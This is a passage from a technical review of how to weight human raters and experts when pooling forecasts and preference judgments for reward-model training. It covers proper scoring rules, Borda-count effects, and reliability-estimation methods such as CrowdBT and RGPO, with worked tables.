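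Calleo derived corrected scores that allow for dependence, but these do not always produce better forecasts. The simulation compared the pools on 40 new questions using a quantile score, a measure of error unrelated to Cooke's formula. With strongly correlated questions, no cut-off and half of the panel miscalibrated, the weighted pool's error was 83% of the equally weighted pool's with the original scores and 86% with the corrected ones. The original scores did slightly better because they were lower for every expert, with the largest reductions for the miscalibrated ones. Excluding a calibrated expert by mistake did little harm as long as a better-informed one remained. A valid measure of the evidence about an expert's calibration is therefore not necessarily the best basis for a weight.

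The cut-off was more harmful. Pools without it had 13% to 19% less error than equal weights, while pools with it had at most about 6% less and sometimes had more. The experts were simulated, so the exact numbers may not hold for real panels, but the test avoids both weaknesses of the original comparison. The results suggest that much of the benefit comes from weighting people moderately, and that searching for the highest score on the seed questions removes most of that benefit.

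### Proper scoring rules

Many analysts score each forecast separately and average the results. For an event that either happens (x = 1) or does not (x = 0), the two most common scores for a forecast p are

Brier score = (p − x)²

logarithmic loss = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not.

Lower scores are better for both. The Bradley-Terry loss from the first section is the logarithmic loss of a reward model's prediction of which response a rater will choose.

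Both rules are strictly proper. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, define this to mean that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true probabilities, and only by doing so. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

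which is smallest when p = q. The absolute error |p − x| looks just as reasonable but is not proper. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects an error of 0.42 from saying 70% and only 0.30 from saying 100%, so the rule pays for exaggeration.

Requiring a scoring rule to be proper does not settle how to rank forecasters. Suppose that nine of ten events happen. Forecaster F1 gave each of the ten a probability of 0.99, and F2 gave each 0.80.

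| | F1 (0.99) | F2 (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.980 | 0.64 |
| Mean Brier score | **0.098** | 0.100 |
| Logarithmic loss if the event happens | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Logarithmic loss if it does not | 4.61 | 1.61 |
| Mean logarithmic loss | 0.470 | **0.362** |

F1 is better by the Brier score and F2 by the logarithmic loss. The one event that did not happen accounts for 98% of F1's logarithmic loss. The Brier score cannot exceed 1 for a single event, so one badly wrong forecast cannot outweigh as many good ones as it can under the logarithmic loss.

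The winner is the same under both rules for most records. F1 wins if more than 93.4% of the events happen, and F2 wins if fewer than 89.5% do. The choice of rule decides the winner only when the percentage is between these two figures.

The way an analyst turns the scores into weights can also matter. Weights inversely proportional to the mean Brier score are almost equal, at 50.5% for F1 and 49.5% for F2. Weights proportional to the likelihood of the results, which follow from the logarithmic loss, are 25% for F1 and 75% for F2. If both repeat their usual forecasts for an eleventh event, the pooled probability is 0.90 with the first set of weights and 0.85 with the second.

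### Why proper rules disagree

Proper scoring rules all rank a perfect forecaster first, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares the Brier score and the logarithmic loss for yes-or-no events. On average, the Brier score depends only on the distance between the forecast and the true probability. The logarithmic loss also depends on the direction of the error, and when two forecasts are equally far off, it penalizes the one that is too close to certainty more.

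Machete then proved that the two rules can rank forecasts in opposite orders. If one forecast is too confident and another is too cautious by slightly more, the confident one does better on the Brier score and the cautious one does better on the logarithmic loss. F1 and F2 fit this pattern, since F1's 0.99 is 0.09 above the observed frequency and F2's 0.80 is 0.10 below it. Any forecast between 0.80 and 1.00 would beat F2 on the Brier score, but one above about 0.96 would not beat it on the logarithmic loss.

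*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives an example with a continuous quantity that follows a standard normal distribution. Two forecasters center the distribution correctly, but one makes it too wide by some factor and the other makes it too narrow by the same factor. The logarithmic score favors the wide forecast. The continuous ranked probability score, a proper rule that weather forecasters often use, favors the narrow one, and a third proper rule, the spherical score, rates them equally.

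The difference is largest for rare events. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, consider an earthquake with a true probability of 0.001. A forecaster who calls it impossible gets a better Brier score on average than one who gives it a probability of 0.003, because the Brier score compares absolute differences. The logarithmic score compares ratios, and it gives an infinite expected penalty for calling a possible event impossible.

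Du concludes that evaluations should always include the logarithmic score. For continuous quantities, it is the only smooth proper rule that depends solely on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Serafini and colleagues think the choice should depend on the task. Neyman and Roughgarden call the choice a value judgment about whether forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 are nearly the same or very different. The value-judgment argument seems stronger for weighting people, because the best rule depends on how much a confident mistake would harm the person who uses the pool.

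Neyman and Roughgarden also show that a scoring rule corresponds to a natural way of combining forecasts. The Brier score corresponds to the ordinary weighted average, and the logarithmic score to a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If three equally weighted weather models give a hurricane a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of hitting Miami, the average is 35% and the rescaled geometric mean is 31%. Changing the scoring rule can therefore change the combined forecast even if the weights stay the same. With either score, an analyst can also update the weights after each outcome.

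Ten events give little support for any of these rankings. Serafini and colleagues recommend computing a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasters' scores and declaring no winner if it includes zero. For F1 and F2, the difference in mean Brier score is 0.002 with a standard error of 0.036, and the difference in logarithmic loss is 0.11 with a standard error of 0.30. Both intervals include zero, so an analyst who followed this advice would not rank the two forecasters.

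### Contribution to the crowd

All of these scores judge people one at a time, although the analyst wants a good pooled forecast. David Budescu and Eva Chen's contribution weighted model, which a student thesis by van Schaik discusses alongside Cooke's, scores people by how much they improve the group's average forecast. The analyst scores the average with and without each person, then weights those who improve it in proportion to the improvement and gives the rest no weight.

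The results can differ sharply from individual accuracy. Suppose two events both happen.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| Average of all three | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.181 |

C is the least accurate of the three, but removing C would raise the average forecast's Brier score to 0.250. Removing A would leave the score almost unchanged, at 0.181, because B makes identical forecasts. C's contribution is a hundred times A's. The method thus avoids a weakness of the Dawid-Skene model, which treats raters as independent even when they make the same mistakes.

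It also shows how a sensible score can produce a poor weight. C would get 98% of the total weight, and the weighted pool would have a Brier score of 0.315, far worse than the plain average. C was valuable for offsetting A and B, and is much less valuable alone. With more people and more events, contributions are less lopsided, but they still measure what a person adds to one particular crowd. If a developer replaces half of the other raters, a rater's contribution can change even if their judgments stay the same.

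### The case for equal weights

Equal weights need no track record, so they contain no estimation error. Estimated weights are better only if the benefit of capturing real differences in skill exceeds the harm from chance differences in scores, which is difficult with few questions. If two raters are each right 80% of the time, their scores on ten gold questions will differ by two or more correct answers in 39% of cases. Any rule that favors the higher scorer will then give equally accurate raters different weights by chance.

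*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) shows how unstable the weights can be. Three experts in motor neurone disease answered ten seed questions, and Cooke's method gave the experts weights of 0, 0.52 and 0.48. Four of the questions asked for a number of patients per 100,000 rather than a percentage, and the first expert's answers to these were very different from the others'. Without these four questions, the weights would have been 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29. The first expert may have had trouble with the unusual scale, which would be weak evidence about their knowledge of the disease.

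Williams and colleagues cite an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments. Few experts will ever answer that many seed questions. Colson and Cooke's own figures show that expert weights fluctuate strongly until the training set includes about 70% of the seed questions, and removing a single question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

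The specialists also answered the seed questions again after a structured group discussion, a method that uses no numerical weights. Cooke's weights had the lowest squared error of the median (14.7, against 18.8 for discussion and 26.6 for equal weights), but discussion had the best logarithmic score (34.9, against 36.3 and 37.3 for the other two methods; lower is better). With only three people and ten questions, these results illustrate how the methods can differ but don't establish which is best.

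Equal weights are a poor choice when skill varies widely and the record is long enough to show it. In two of Cooke and Goossens's radiation panels, the equally weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.001, while the weighted pool scored 0.52 in one and 0.25 in the other. As a compromise between equal weights and giving one expert all the weight, an analyst can shrink everyone's score toward the group average, as the hierarchical models in the section on Dawid-Skene do, or leave out the cut-off.

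### Preference judgments without outcomes

Most comparisons between AI responses have no later event that shows which choice was right. Cooke and Goossens address this situation. They recommend performance weights only for reaching rational consensus, in which the parties agree on a method before they know its result. If an analyst cannot find seed questions on which performance is relevant to the real questions, they say, the analyst cannot reach this goal and should choose another.

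One alternative is a census, which describes the range of opinion in a community and weights people by how representative they are. Guidance on earthquake hazards from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that an outlier on a panel of five might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if only about one expert in a hundred holds that view. The other alternative is political consensus, in which each group of stakeholders has the same number of seats and everyone has equal weight. In Coyne's terms, these raters represent the public, and a good track record doesn't entitle a representative to more influence.

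Analysts who lack seed questions sometimes weight experts by reputation. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang, in *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, found that reputation-based weights, such as citation counts, beat equal weights in most cases, but that the resulting pools were sometimes unacceptably inaccurate. Dong and colleagues add that critics fault such weights for often excluding people from industry, who publish little. A developer who gives credentialed raters more weight on questions of taste is also relying on reputation, and has no outcomes to check the weights against.

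Some comparisons have checkable answers, for example when one response contains a false claim or code that fails its tests. Performance weights make sense for these comparisons, but the evidence from general-knowledge questions is a reason not to use the same weights for pairs that differ only in tone.

The problem of dependent seed questions also carries over. Twenty gold pairs that all contrast a long answer with a short one are close to a single question about length, asked twenty times. A rater who disagrees with the expert about length will fail most of them and seem very inaccurate, even though the developer has learned only about that one disagreement.

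Developers could also create an outcome to score against by asking raters to forecast something, such as the share of users who will prefer the first response, and then asking a sample of users. Proper scoring rules would then fully apply, and developers would have to choose between the Brier and logarithmic scores. But a proper rule encourages honesty only about the quantity being scored. A rater who likes concise answers but knows that most users like detailed ones will get the best expected score by predicting the users' choice. Similarly, if an expert provides the reference label, the rater does best by predicting the expert's label, and the data need not reflect the rater's own preference.

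## From a rater's score to a shift in the learned reward

The rater in the first section matched the researchers on 80 of 100 comparisons and the majority on 55, so their reliability score is 0.80 under one accuracy rule and 0.55 under the other. How much this difference affects the trained model depends on the formula that turns scores into weights, and on whether the raters who gain weight have different preferences from those who lose it.

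### From scores to weights

The crudest formula is a cut-off, which gives equal weight to every rater who reaches a certain score and none to the rest. Proportional weights equal either the accuracy p or p − 0.5, and the second version gives no weight to a rater who guesses. The log-odds weight is log(p/(1 − p)).

| Accuracy p | Cut-off at 0.75 | p − 0.5 | Log-odds weight | Slope of the log-odds weight |
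|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 4.2 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 6.3 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.45 | 2.94 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.49 | 4.60 | 101 |

If the developer starts checking answers against the majority instead of the researchers, the rater above loses 31% of their weight when weights equal p, 86% with log-odds weights, and all of it with the cut-off.

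The log-odds weight has the strongest theoretical justification. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that it gives the most accurate vote if the accuracies are known, raters err independently, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof. Either A is better, so that everyone who chose A is right and everyone who chose B is wrong, or the reverse is true. The probability of the votes is

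∏_(i chose A) p_i · ∏_(j chose B) (1 − p_j) if A is better, and

∏_(i chose A) (1 − p_i) · ∏_(j chose B) p_j if B is better.

The best decision is the one that makes the votes more probable. Dividing the first expression by the second and taking logarithms shows that A should win if

Σ_(i chose A) log(p_i/(1 − p_i)) > Σ_(j chose B) log(p_j/(1 − p_j)).

*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (Liu and Wang, 2019) expresses the Dawid-Skene model's estimate of the true label as the same kind of weighted vote.

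The slope of the log-odds weight is 1/(p(1 − p)), so a small change in accuracy changes the weight most when accuracy is close to 1. Raising an accuracy from 0.60 to 0.61 adds 0.04 to the weight, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. A rater whose accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.95 loses more weight than one whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.50. Suppose raters with accuracies of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 choose A, and a rater with an accuracy of 0.99 chooses B. A wins with a total weight of 4.74 to B's 4.60. If the rater who chose B had answered two more of 1,000 gold questions correctly, their accuracy would be 0.992, their weight would be 4.82, and B would win.

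Simpler weights often work almost as well. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, when each rater's accuracy p is known, weighting by p − 0.5 instead of the log-odds never lowers the chance of a correct decision by more than 1/16, or about six percentage points.

Log-odds weights can also do badly when raters share mistakes. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined the votes of 38 AI judges on pairs of responses with objectively correct answers. Log-odds weights picked the right response 73.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for an unweighted majority, but their logarithmic loss was 1.23, worse than the 0.69 from always answering 50%. Many of the judges came from the same model families, so the formula probably counted shared errors as independent evidence. Keeping only the three most accurate judges gave higher accuracy (80.3%) and lower loss (0.50).

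Li nevertheless recommends keeping all the judges and rescaling the pooled probabilities to fit known answers, which reduced the loss to 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the top three. These figures are hard to interpret. Each wrong decision has a loss of at least 0.69, so a mean of 0.016 allows errors on only about 2% of pairs, yet the same votes were wrong on 26% before rescaling. The most likely explanation is that the correct response nearly always had the same label, a pattern the rescaling could fit without using the judges' votes.

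### Short records

*Towards Group Learning* (2022) notes that the log-odds rule is optimal only with the raters' true accuracies, but a developer can only estimate these from each rater's record of k correct answers to m questions. If the developer uses k/m as the accuracy, even a rater who has answered just one question, correctly, gets an infinite weight. EM has the same problem without smoothing. The estimated weight is also least certain for the best raters. With 100 questions, its standard error is about 0.20 for a rater with an accuracy of 0.60 and 0.46 for one with an accuracy of 0.95.

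The remedy is again a prior. Adding α imaginary correct answers and β wrong ones shrinks short records toward the average rater's, and the weight becomes

log((α + k)/(β + m − k)).

Berend and Kontorovich show that this weight is optimal if the raters' accuracies follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If raters on a project are right 80% of the time on average, a developer might choose α = 8 and β = 2.

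| Record | Weight without shrinkage | Weight with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 2.20 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 100 of 100 | infinite | 3.99 |

An average rater gets six or fewer out of ten right 12% of the time, so a score of 6 out of 10 is weak evidence of poor judgment. A score of 60 out of 100 is much stronger evidence, and shrinkage barely changes the weight given to a rater with that score.

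Berend and Kontorovich simulated panels of five experts with accuracies drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Log-odds weights without shrinkage outperformed the simple weight p − 0.5 only after about 60 questions per expert. Log-odds weights with shrinkage did better than both for any number of questions, but they had an advantage because they assume the same distribution of accuracies that the simulation used.

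Shrinkage also reduces the effect of a new accuracy rule on raters with short records. If a new reference label lowers someone's score from 10 out of 10 to 6, their weight falls from 2.20 to 0.85. Without shrinkage, it would fall from infinity to 0.41. But shrinkage cannot correct a rule that measures the wrong thing, because a longer record under that rule only makes the developer more certain of the wrong score.

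### From weights to rewards

The proof for log-odds weights covers votes that decide a label, not weights on the training loss. If three raters, each with an accuracy of 0.80, split two to one for A, there is an 80% chance that A is better. Putting the same equal weights in the loss makes the reward model predict a 67% preference for A, which is A's share of the weight.

This follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. For a single pair, let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B, and let q_i be the rate at which rater i prefers A. With weights w_i and plenty of judgments from each rater, the average loss is proportional to

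L(d) = −Σ_i w_i [q_i log σ(d) + (1 − q_i) log(1 − σ(d))].

The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and that of log(1 − σ(d)) is −σ(d), so the slope of the loss is

L′(d) = Σ_i w_i (σ(d) − q_i).

The slope is zero when

σ(d) = Σ_i w_i q_i / Σ_i w_i.

This is the only minimum, because the slope always rises with d when the weights are positive. The predicted preference is therefore the weighted mean of the raters' preference rates, which stays the same if every weight is doubled. The reward gap is the log-odds of that mean.

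Suppose 60% of raters prefer A with a probability of 0.7, and the other 40% prefer A with a probability of 0.2.

| Weight of the 60% | Weight of the 40% | Predicted preference for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.575 | +0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.414 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.700 | +0.85 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.200 | −1.39 |

With equal weights, the model scores A and B equally. Halving the smaller group's weight makes it score A higher, and halving the larger group's weight makes it score B higher. The raters make the same choices in every row.

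Changing the expert is enough to produce such a reversal. Suppose the gold questions resemble this pair and each rater's weight equals their accuracy. If the expert prefers A, the groups' accuracies are 0.7 and 0.2, and the reward gap is +0.49. If the expert prefers B, their accuracies are 0.3 and 0.8, and the gap is −0.49.

Training can turn small gaps in learned reward into large changes in behavior. Ideally, reinforcement learning with a drift penalty makes the probability of each response proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's learned reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). If A and B start out equally likely and β is 1, the gaps of +0.30 and −0.35 give A probabilities of 57.5% and 41%. If β is 10, they give A probabilities of 95% and 3%.

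The example was chosen to be close, and most pairs need a larger difference in weights to reverse. If the larger group prefers A 90% of the time instead of 70%, equal weights give 0.62, and the smaller group needs more than twice the larger group's weight to make B the preferred response. If both groups prefer A more than half the time, no positive weights can make B the preferred response.

### Many responses and the Borda count

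When raters compare more than two responses to a prompt, the same calculation leads to the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that standard training ranks responses by Borda count when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is.

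Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case in which the preference rates for all pairs are known and each response can have any reward. At the minimum of the loss, every response a satisfies

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a preferred to b).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of a. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(a), so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher reward. If the developer weights the raters and the same mix of raters judges each pair, P becomes the weighted mean from the previous section. Reweighting raters is then equivalent to giving some voters more ballots than others in a Borda election.

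Suppose 60 raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 raters rank them B, C, A.

| Borda count | Equal weights | Weight of the 40 halved | Weight of the 40 halved, near-copy of C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, B gets the highest reward even though 60% of raters prefer A to B, because nobody ranks B last. Cutting the smaller group's weight by more than a quarter gives A the highest reward. The last column shows that the effect of the weights also depends on which responses the developer sampled. Adding a near-copy of C gives B another response that it easily beats, so halving the smaller group's weight only produces a tie. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that reduces this problem by giving less weight to responses with many close neighbors.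 Because these weights apply to responses, they don't change the balance between raters.

If the developer takes the majority vote on each pair before training, responses rank instead by the number of pairwise contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Under equal weights, A wins both of its contests and comes first. The ranking also depends on how much data there is for each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single rater judges each comparison.

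The Borda count ignores how much each rater cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 units per user on average, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons. Scoring raters by agreement with the majority would make the problem worse, because the low-income students would have the lowest scores.

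### When a new rule is harmless

Changing the rule does little damage when raters share one preference ordering and differ only in how often they make mistakes. Suppose each rater prefers A to B with the probability given by Shejole and colleagues' formula, σ(β_i · (u(A) − u(B))), with the same u for everyone and a positive β_i. If A is better, every rater prefers it more than half the time, so any weighted average of their preference rates is also above half. With a difference of 1 in u, a rater with β = 1 prefers A 73% of the time and one with β = 0.2 does so 55% of the time. Changing the weights on these two raters moves the learned gap between 0.2 and 1, so A stays ahead. The full ranking also stays the same, because a response with a higher u has a higher Borda count under any positive weights.

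Good weights still reduce the amount of data needed. If two raters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, a simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, while a vote with log-odds weights is right 92.7% of the time. Both figures approach 100% as more such raters vote.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyze a similar case for classifiers, where the raters all follow the same linear rule but differ in reliability. Given enough items with normally distributed features, training on every label and training on the majority vote both recover the direction of that rule, so they agree about which label is more likely. If the developer uses every label and models the raters' errors correctly, the variance of the estimated direction falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of raters per item. With majority labels, it falls only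 in proportion to 1/√m. If the error model is wrong, adding raters eventually stops improving the estimate from all labels but keeps improving the estimate from majority labels. Majority labels also make the classifier overconfident, and more so as m grows.

Even when raters share the same preferences, the learned ranking can be wrong if different raters judge different pairs. Suppose A is better than B, which is better than C. Careless raters judge both of A's comparisons, so A beats B only 52% of the time and C only 55%. Careful raters judge B against C, and B wins 95% of the time. The Borda count, or average win rate, is 0.535 for A and 0.715 for B, so the reward model ranks B first. Assigning raters to pairs at random avoids this.

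Because its parameters are shared, a reward model with limited flexibility may score B above A even though every rater prefers A. Earlier work had proved this for linear rewards, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks.

One of their examples has a single rater, who cares about two features of the responses, the second more than the first. In one comparison, the responses differ greatly in the first feature. In a second comparison, they differ slightly in both features, in opposite directions. If the model can give the features only a limited total weight, it reduces the loss most by putting nearly all of that weight on the first feature, and so it gets the second comparison wrong.

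Disagreement between raters can limit the model in a similar way, because the fit penalizes large reward gaps on pairs that people dispute. New reliability weights change which comparisons most influence the fit, so they could reverse the model's ranking of a pair on which everyone agrees. Hollender and Kraiczy chose their examples to produce this failure, and they don't show how often it happens in large reward models. They also prove that, for linear rewards and under some further assumptions, the failure disappears when the differences between compared responses are equal in size and spread evenly across all directions.

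The weights matter most when groups of raters consistently prefer different things. The 40% in the two-group example may value something the others don't, or they may share a bias toward long answers. Reducing their weight overrides a legitimate preference in the first case and reduces a bias in the second, but the calculation is the same, so choosing the weights means choosing an objective. More data of the same kind makes the estimate of that objective more precise but doesn't help choose the objective. If every rater has the same bias, no positive weights will remove it.

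### The case for treating disagreement as noise

Many researchers still model all disagreement as error around one set of preferences. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) give each rater a separate rationality parameter but assume that everyone shares the same utility function, and they leave conflicts of values to social choice theory. A shared utility function is a sensible assumption for one of their applications, choosing between COVID-19 tests of different cost and reliability, because each test result is evidence about a fact.

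The noise view can also hold when raters have some real differences in taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks responses by their average utility if raters' deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every response (apart from some unusual distributions). Raters may therefore want different things without distorting the ranking, as long as all responses are equally divisive.

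An experiment by the same researchers illustrates how demanding that condition is. They gave each alternative a value, *a*, between 0 and 1. If *a* was below 0.8, everyone's utility was *a*. If it was 0.8 or higher, half the population had a utility of 2*a* and the other half had zero, so the average was still *a*. The learned utilities closely followed the Borda count, which is 0.5 for both the divisive alternative at *a* = 0.9 and the uncontroversial one at *a* = 0.4, although the second has less than half the average utility of the first.

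If raters are there to extend the designers' judgments, the developer can treat disagreement as noise by definition. Coyne argues that the designers then have no reason to defer to a rater who disagrees with them. Coyne adds that when a majority and a minority have very different preferences, weighting by group membership may be appropriate if raters provide evidence or represent the public, but probably not if they extend the designers' views.

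A more practical defense is that the alternatives also have problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also warn that a system that responded fully to strong preferences could cater to the most extreme users. A developer who increases a minority's weight because its members seem to care more relies on information that the comparisons do not contain.

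The data may not even show that groups exist. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each rater makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between A and B looks the same as one split evenly between strong supporters of each. In the two-group example, equal weights give a preference of 0.50, the same as if every rater chose at random.

A second comparison from each rater can reveal the difference. If every rater in that example judged two pairs of the same kind, they would choose the same kind of response both times in 62% of cases, compared with 50% for coin-flippers. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. However, the developer would still not know whether the groups differ in their values or one of them keeps making the same mistake.

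## Preference-learning methods that estimate rater reliability

The calculations in the previous section took the raters' weights as given. Few projects have enough expert labels to score every rater, so developers often estimate the weights from the preference data itself. Any such method still needs a reference label. It may compare a rater's choices with rewards fitted to everyone's choices, with a hidden "true" preference, with the predictions of the model in training, or with a later outcome. The same rater can score well against one of these references and badly against another.

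### Rewards fitted to everyone's choices

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, wanted to rank items such as documents and images from crowdworkers' comparisons. Their model, CrowdBT, gives rater k a reliability score η_k between 0 and 1 and assumes that

P(rater k prefers A to B) = η_k · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η_k) · σ(r(B) − r(A)).

CrowdBT gives each rater a reliability score η. A rater with η = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 tends to choose the option with the lower reward. CrowdBT fits the rewards and scores together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so raters get high scores when the rewards estimated from everyone's choices predict their own. It shares the Dawid-Skene model's mirror-image problem, because reversing the sign of every reward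 and replacing each η with 1 − η leaves the likelihood unchanged.

The formula from Shejole and colleagues in the first section, σ(β_s · (r(A) − r(B))), uses the same reference label but models mistakes differently. The table shows how often each formula predicts that a mediocre rater will pick the better response.

| Reward difference | CrowdBT, η = 0.8 | Multiplier, β_s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 62% |
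| 3 | 77% | 82% |
| 5 | 80% | 92% |

CrowdBT allows for slips, such as misclicks, even when one response is far better. If a model instead multiplies the reward difference by a reliability factor for each rater, errors should become rare as the difference grows, so a mistake on an obvious pair lowers the rater's estimated reliability more. Two developers who agree on the rewards but use different models could therefore rank a careless expert and a careful novice differently.

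Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, point out that CrowdBT treats a rater who often picks the item on the left as random. The rater gets an η near 0.5 and loses almost all influence, even though some of their choices were sound. The paper's alternative, factorBT, assumes that a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with some probability and otherwise reacts to features that should not matter, such as screen position or background design. It estimates both that probability and the reaction to those features for each rater, so it can still use the rater's unbiased choices.

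The developer has to list the irrelevant features in advance, and this list is part of the accuracy rule. If length is on the list, factorBT treats a preference for long answers as a bias to remove. Otherwise, that preference can raise the rewards of long answers.

### Raters with known noise levels

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, use the multiplier formula but assume that the developer already knows each rater's β, which they call rationality. Their algorithm chooses which rater to ask about each new pair. For each available rater, it calculates how accurate its estimate of the rewards would be, on average, after that rater's answer. It then asks the rater with the highest expected accuracy and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule.

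A less rational rater is often the best choice for learning how much better one response is than another. If response A is slightly better than response B, a perfectly rational rater always picks A, which shows the order but not the size of the difference. A noisier rater sometimes picks B, and how often this happens shows how close the two are. When the reward difference is about 1, one answer from a rater with β = 2 gives about 90 times as much Fisher information about the size of the difference as one from a more rational rater with β = 10. Fisher information measures how precisely a quantity can be estimated from data. The more rational rater is still the better choice for a developer who only wants to know which response is better.

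Barnett and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true rewards after enough random queries to raters with any positive, finite β. The choice of raters therefore affects only how fast the estimate converges. The proof assumes that all raters share one reward function, as in the work of Freedman and colleagues described in the previous section, and that the values of β are correct.

A wrong β changes the learned rewards, because a rater's choices determine only the product of β and the reward difference. If a rater picks A over B 73% of the time, the reward difference is 1 when β is 1, and 2 when β is 0.5. If a developer measured β by agreement with an expert, the expert's tastes would therefore affect the size of the learned reward differences.

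### A hidden preference label

Huang and colleagues' method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), turns each judgment into a vote for A, a vote for B or a tie, and then runs the Dawid-Skene model with three possible true labels. A rater's reliability score is their balanced accuracy, so someone who answers at random scores about one third. RGPO discards every pair whose most probable label is a tie.

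For the other pairs, it adds up the reliability scores of the raters on each side, ignoring tie votes. If one side has a share P of the total, the method computes the entropy H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. It then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

weight = ½ · (1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ)).

With the default λ = 1, the weight ranges from 0.50 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote, so an evenly split pair counts more than half as much as a unanimous one. Reliability scores have little effect at this stage. When three raters outvote a fourth and all four have equal scores, the weight is 0.59. It falls to 0.53 if the dissenter scores 0.8 and the others 0.5, and rises to 0.66 if the dissenter scores 0.5 and the others 0.8.

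#### Data and results

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on the helpfulness judgments in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 identified raters, whose scores averaged 0.646 and mostly fell between 0.5 and 0.8. The raters who scored below 0.4 had mostly judged very few pairs, so their scores are weak evidence of their skill.

The HelpSteer2 dataset has 11,824 pairs and does not identify its raters. The researchers instead treated each of the six positions in which a pair's ratings are listed as a single rater, although each position combines the work of many people. Scores for the positions ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, and the researchers interpret the differences as a sign that the positions contain useful information. But NVIDIA collected fourth and fifth ratings mainly for responses on which the first three raters disagreed, so the scores for those positions may reflect harder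 cases rather than better or worse raters.

The researchers trained two small language models with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. An AI judge compared the models' answers with those of a fixed version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Data and training method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B with RGPO |
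|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 | 63.3 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 | 42.9 | 54.6 | 55.8 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 | 31.8 | 44.3 | 46.4 |
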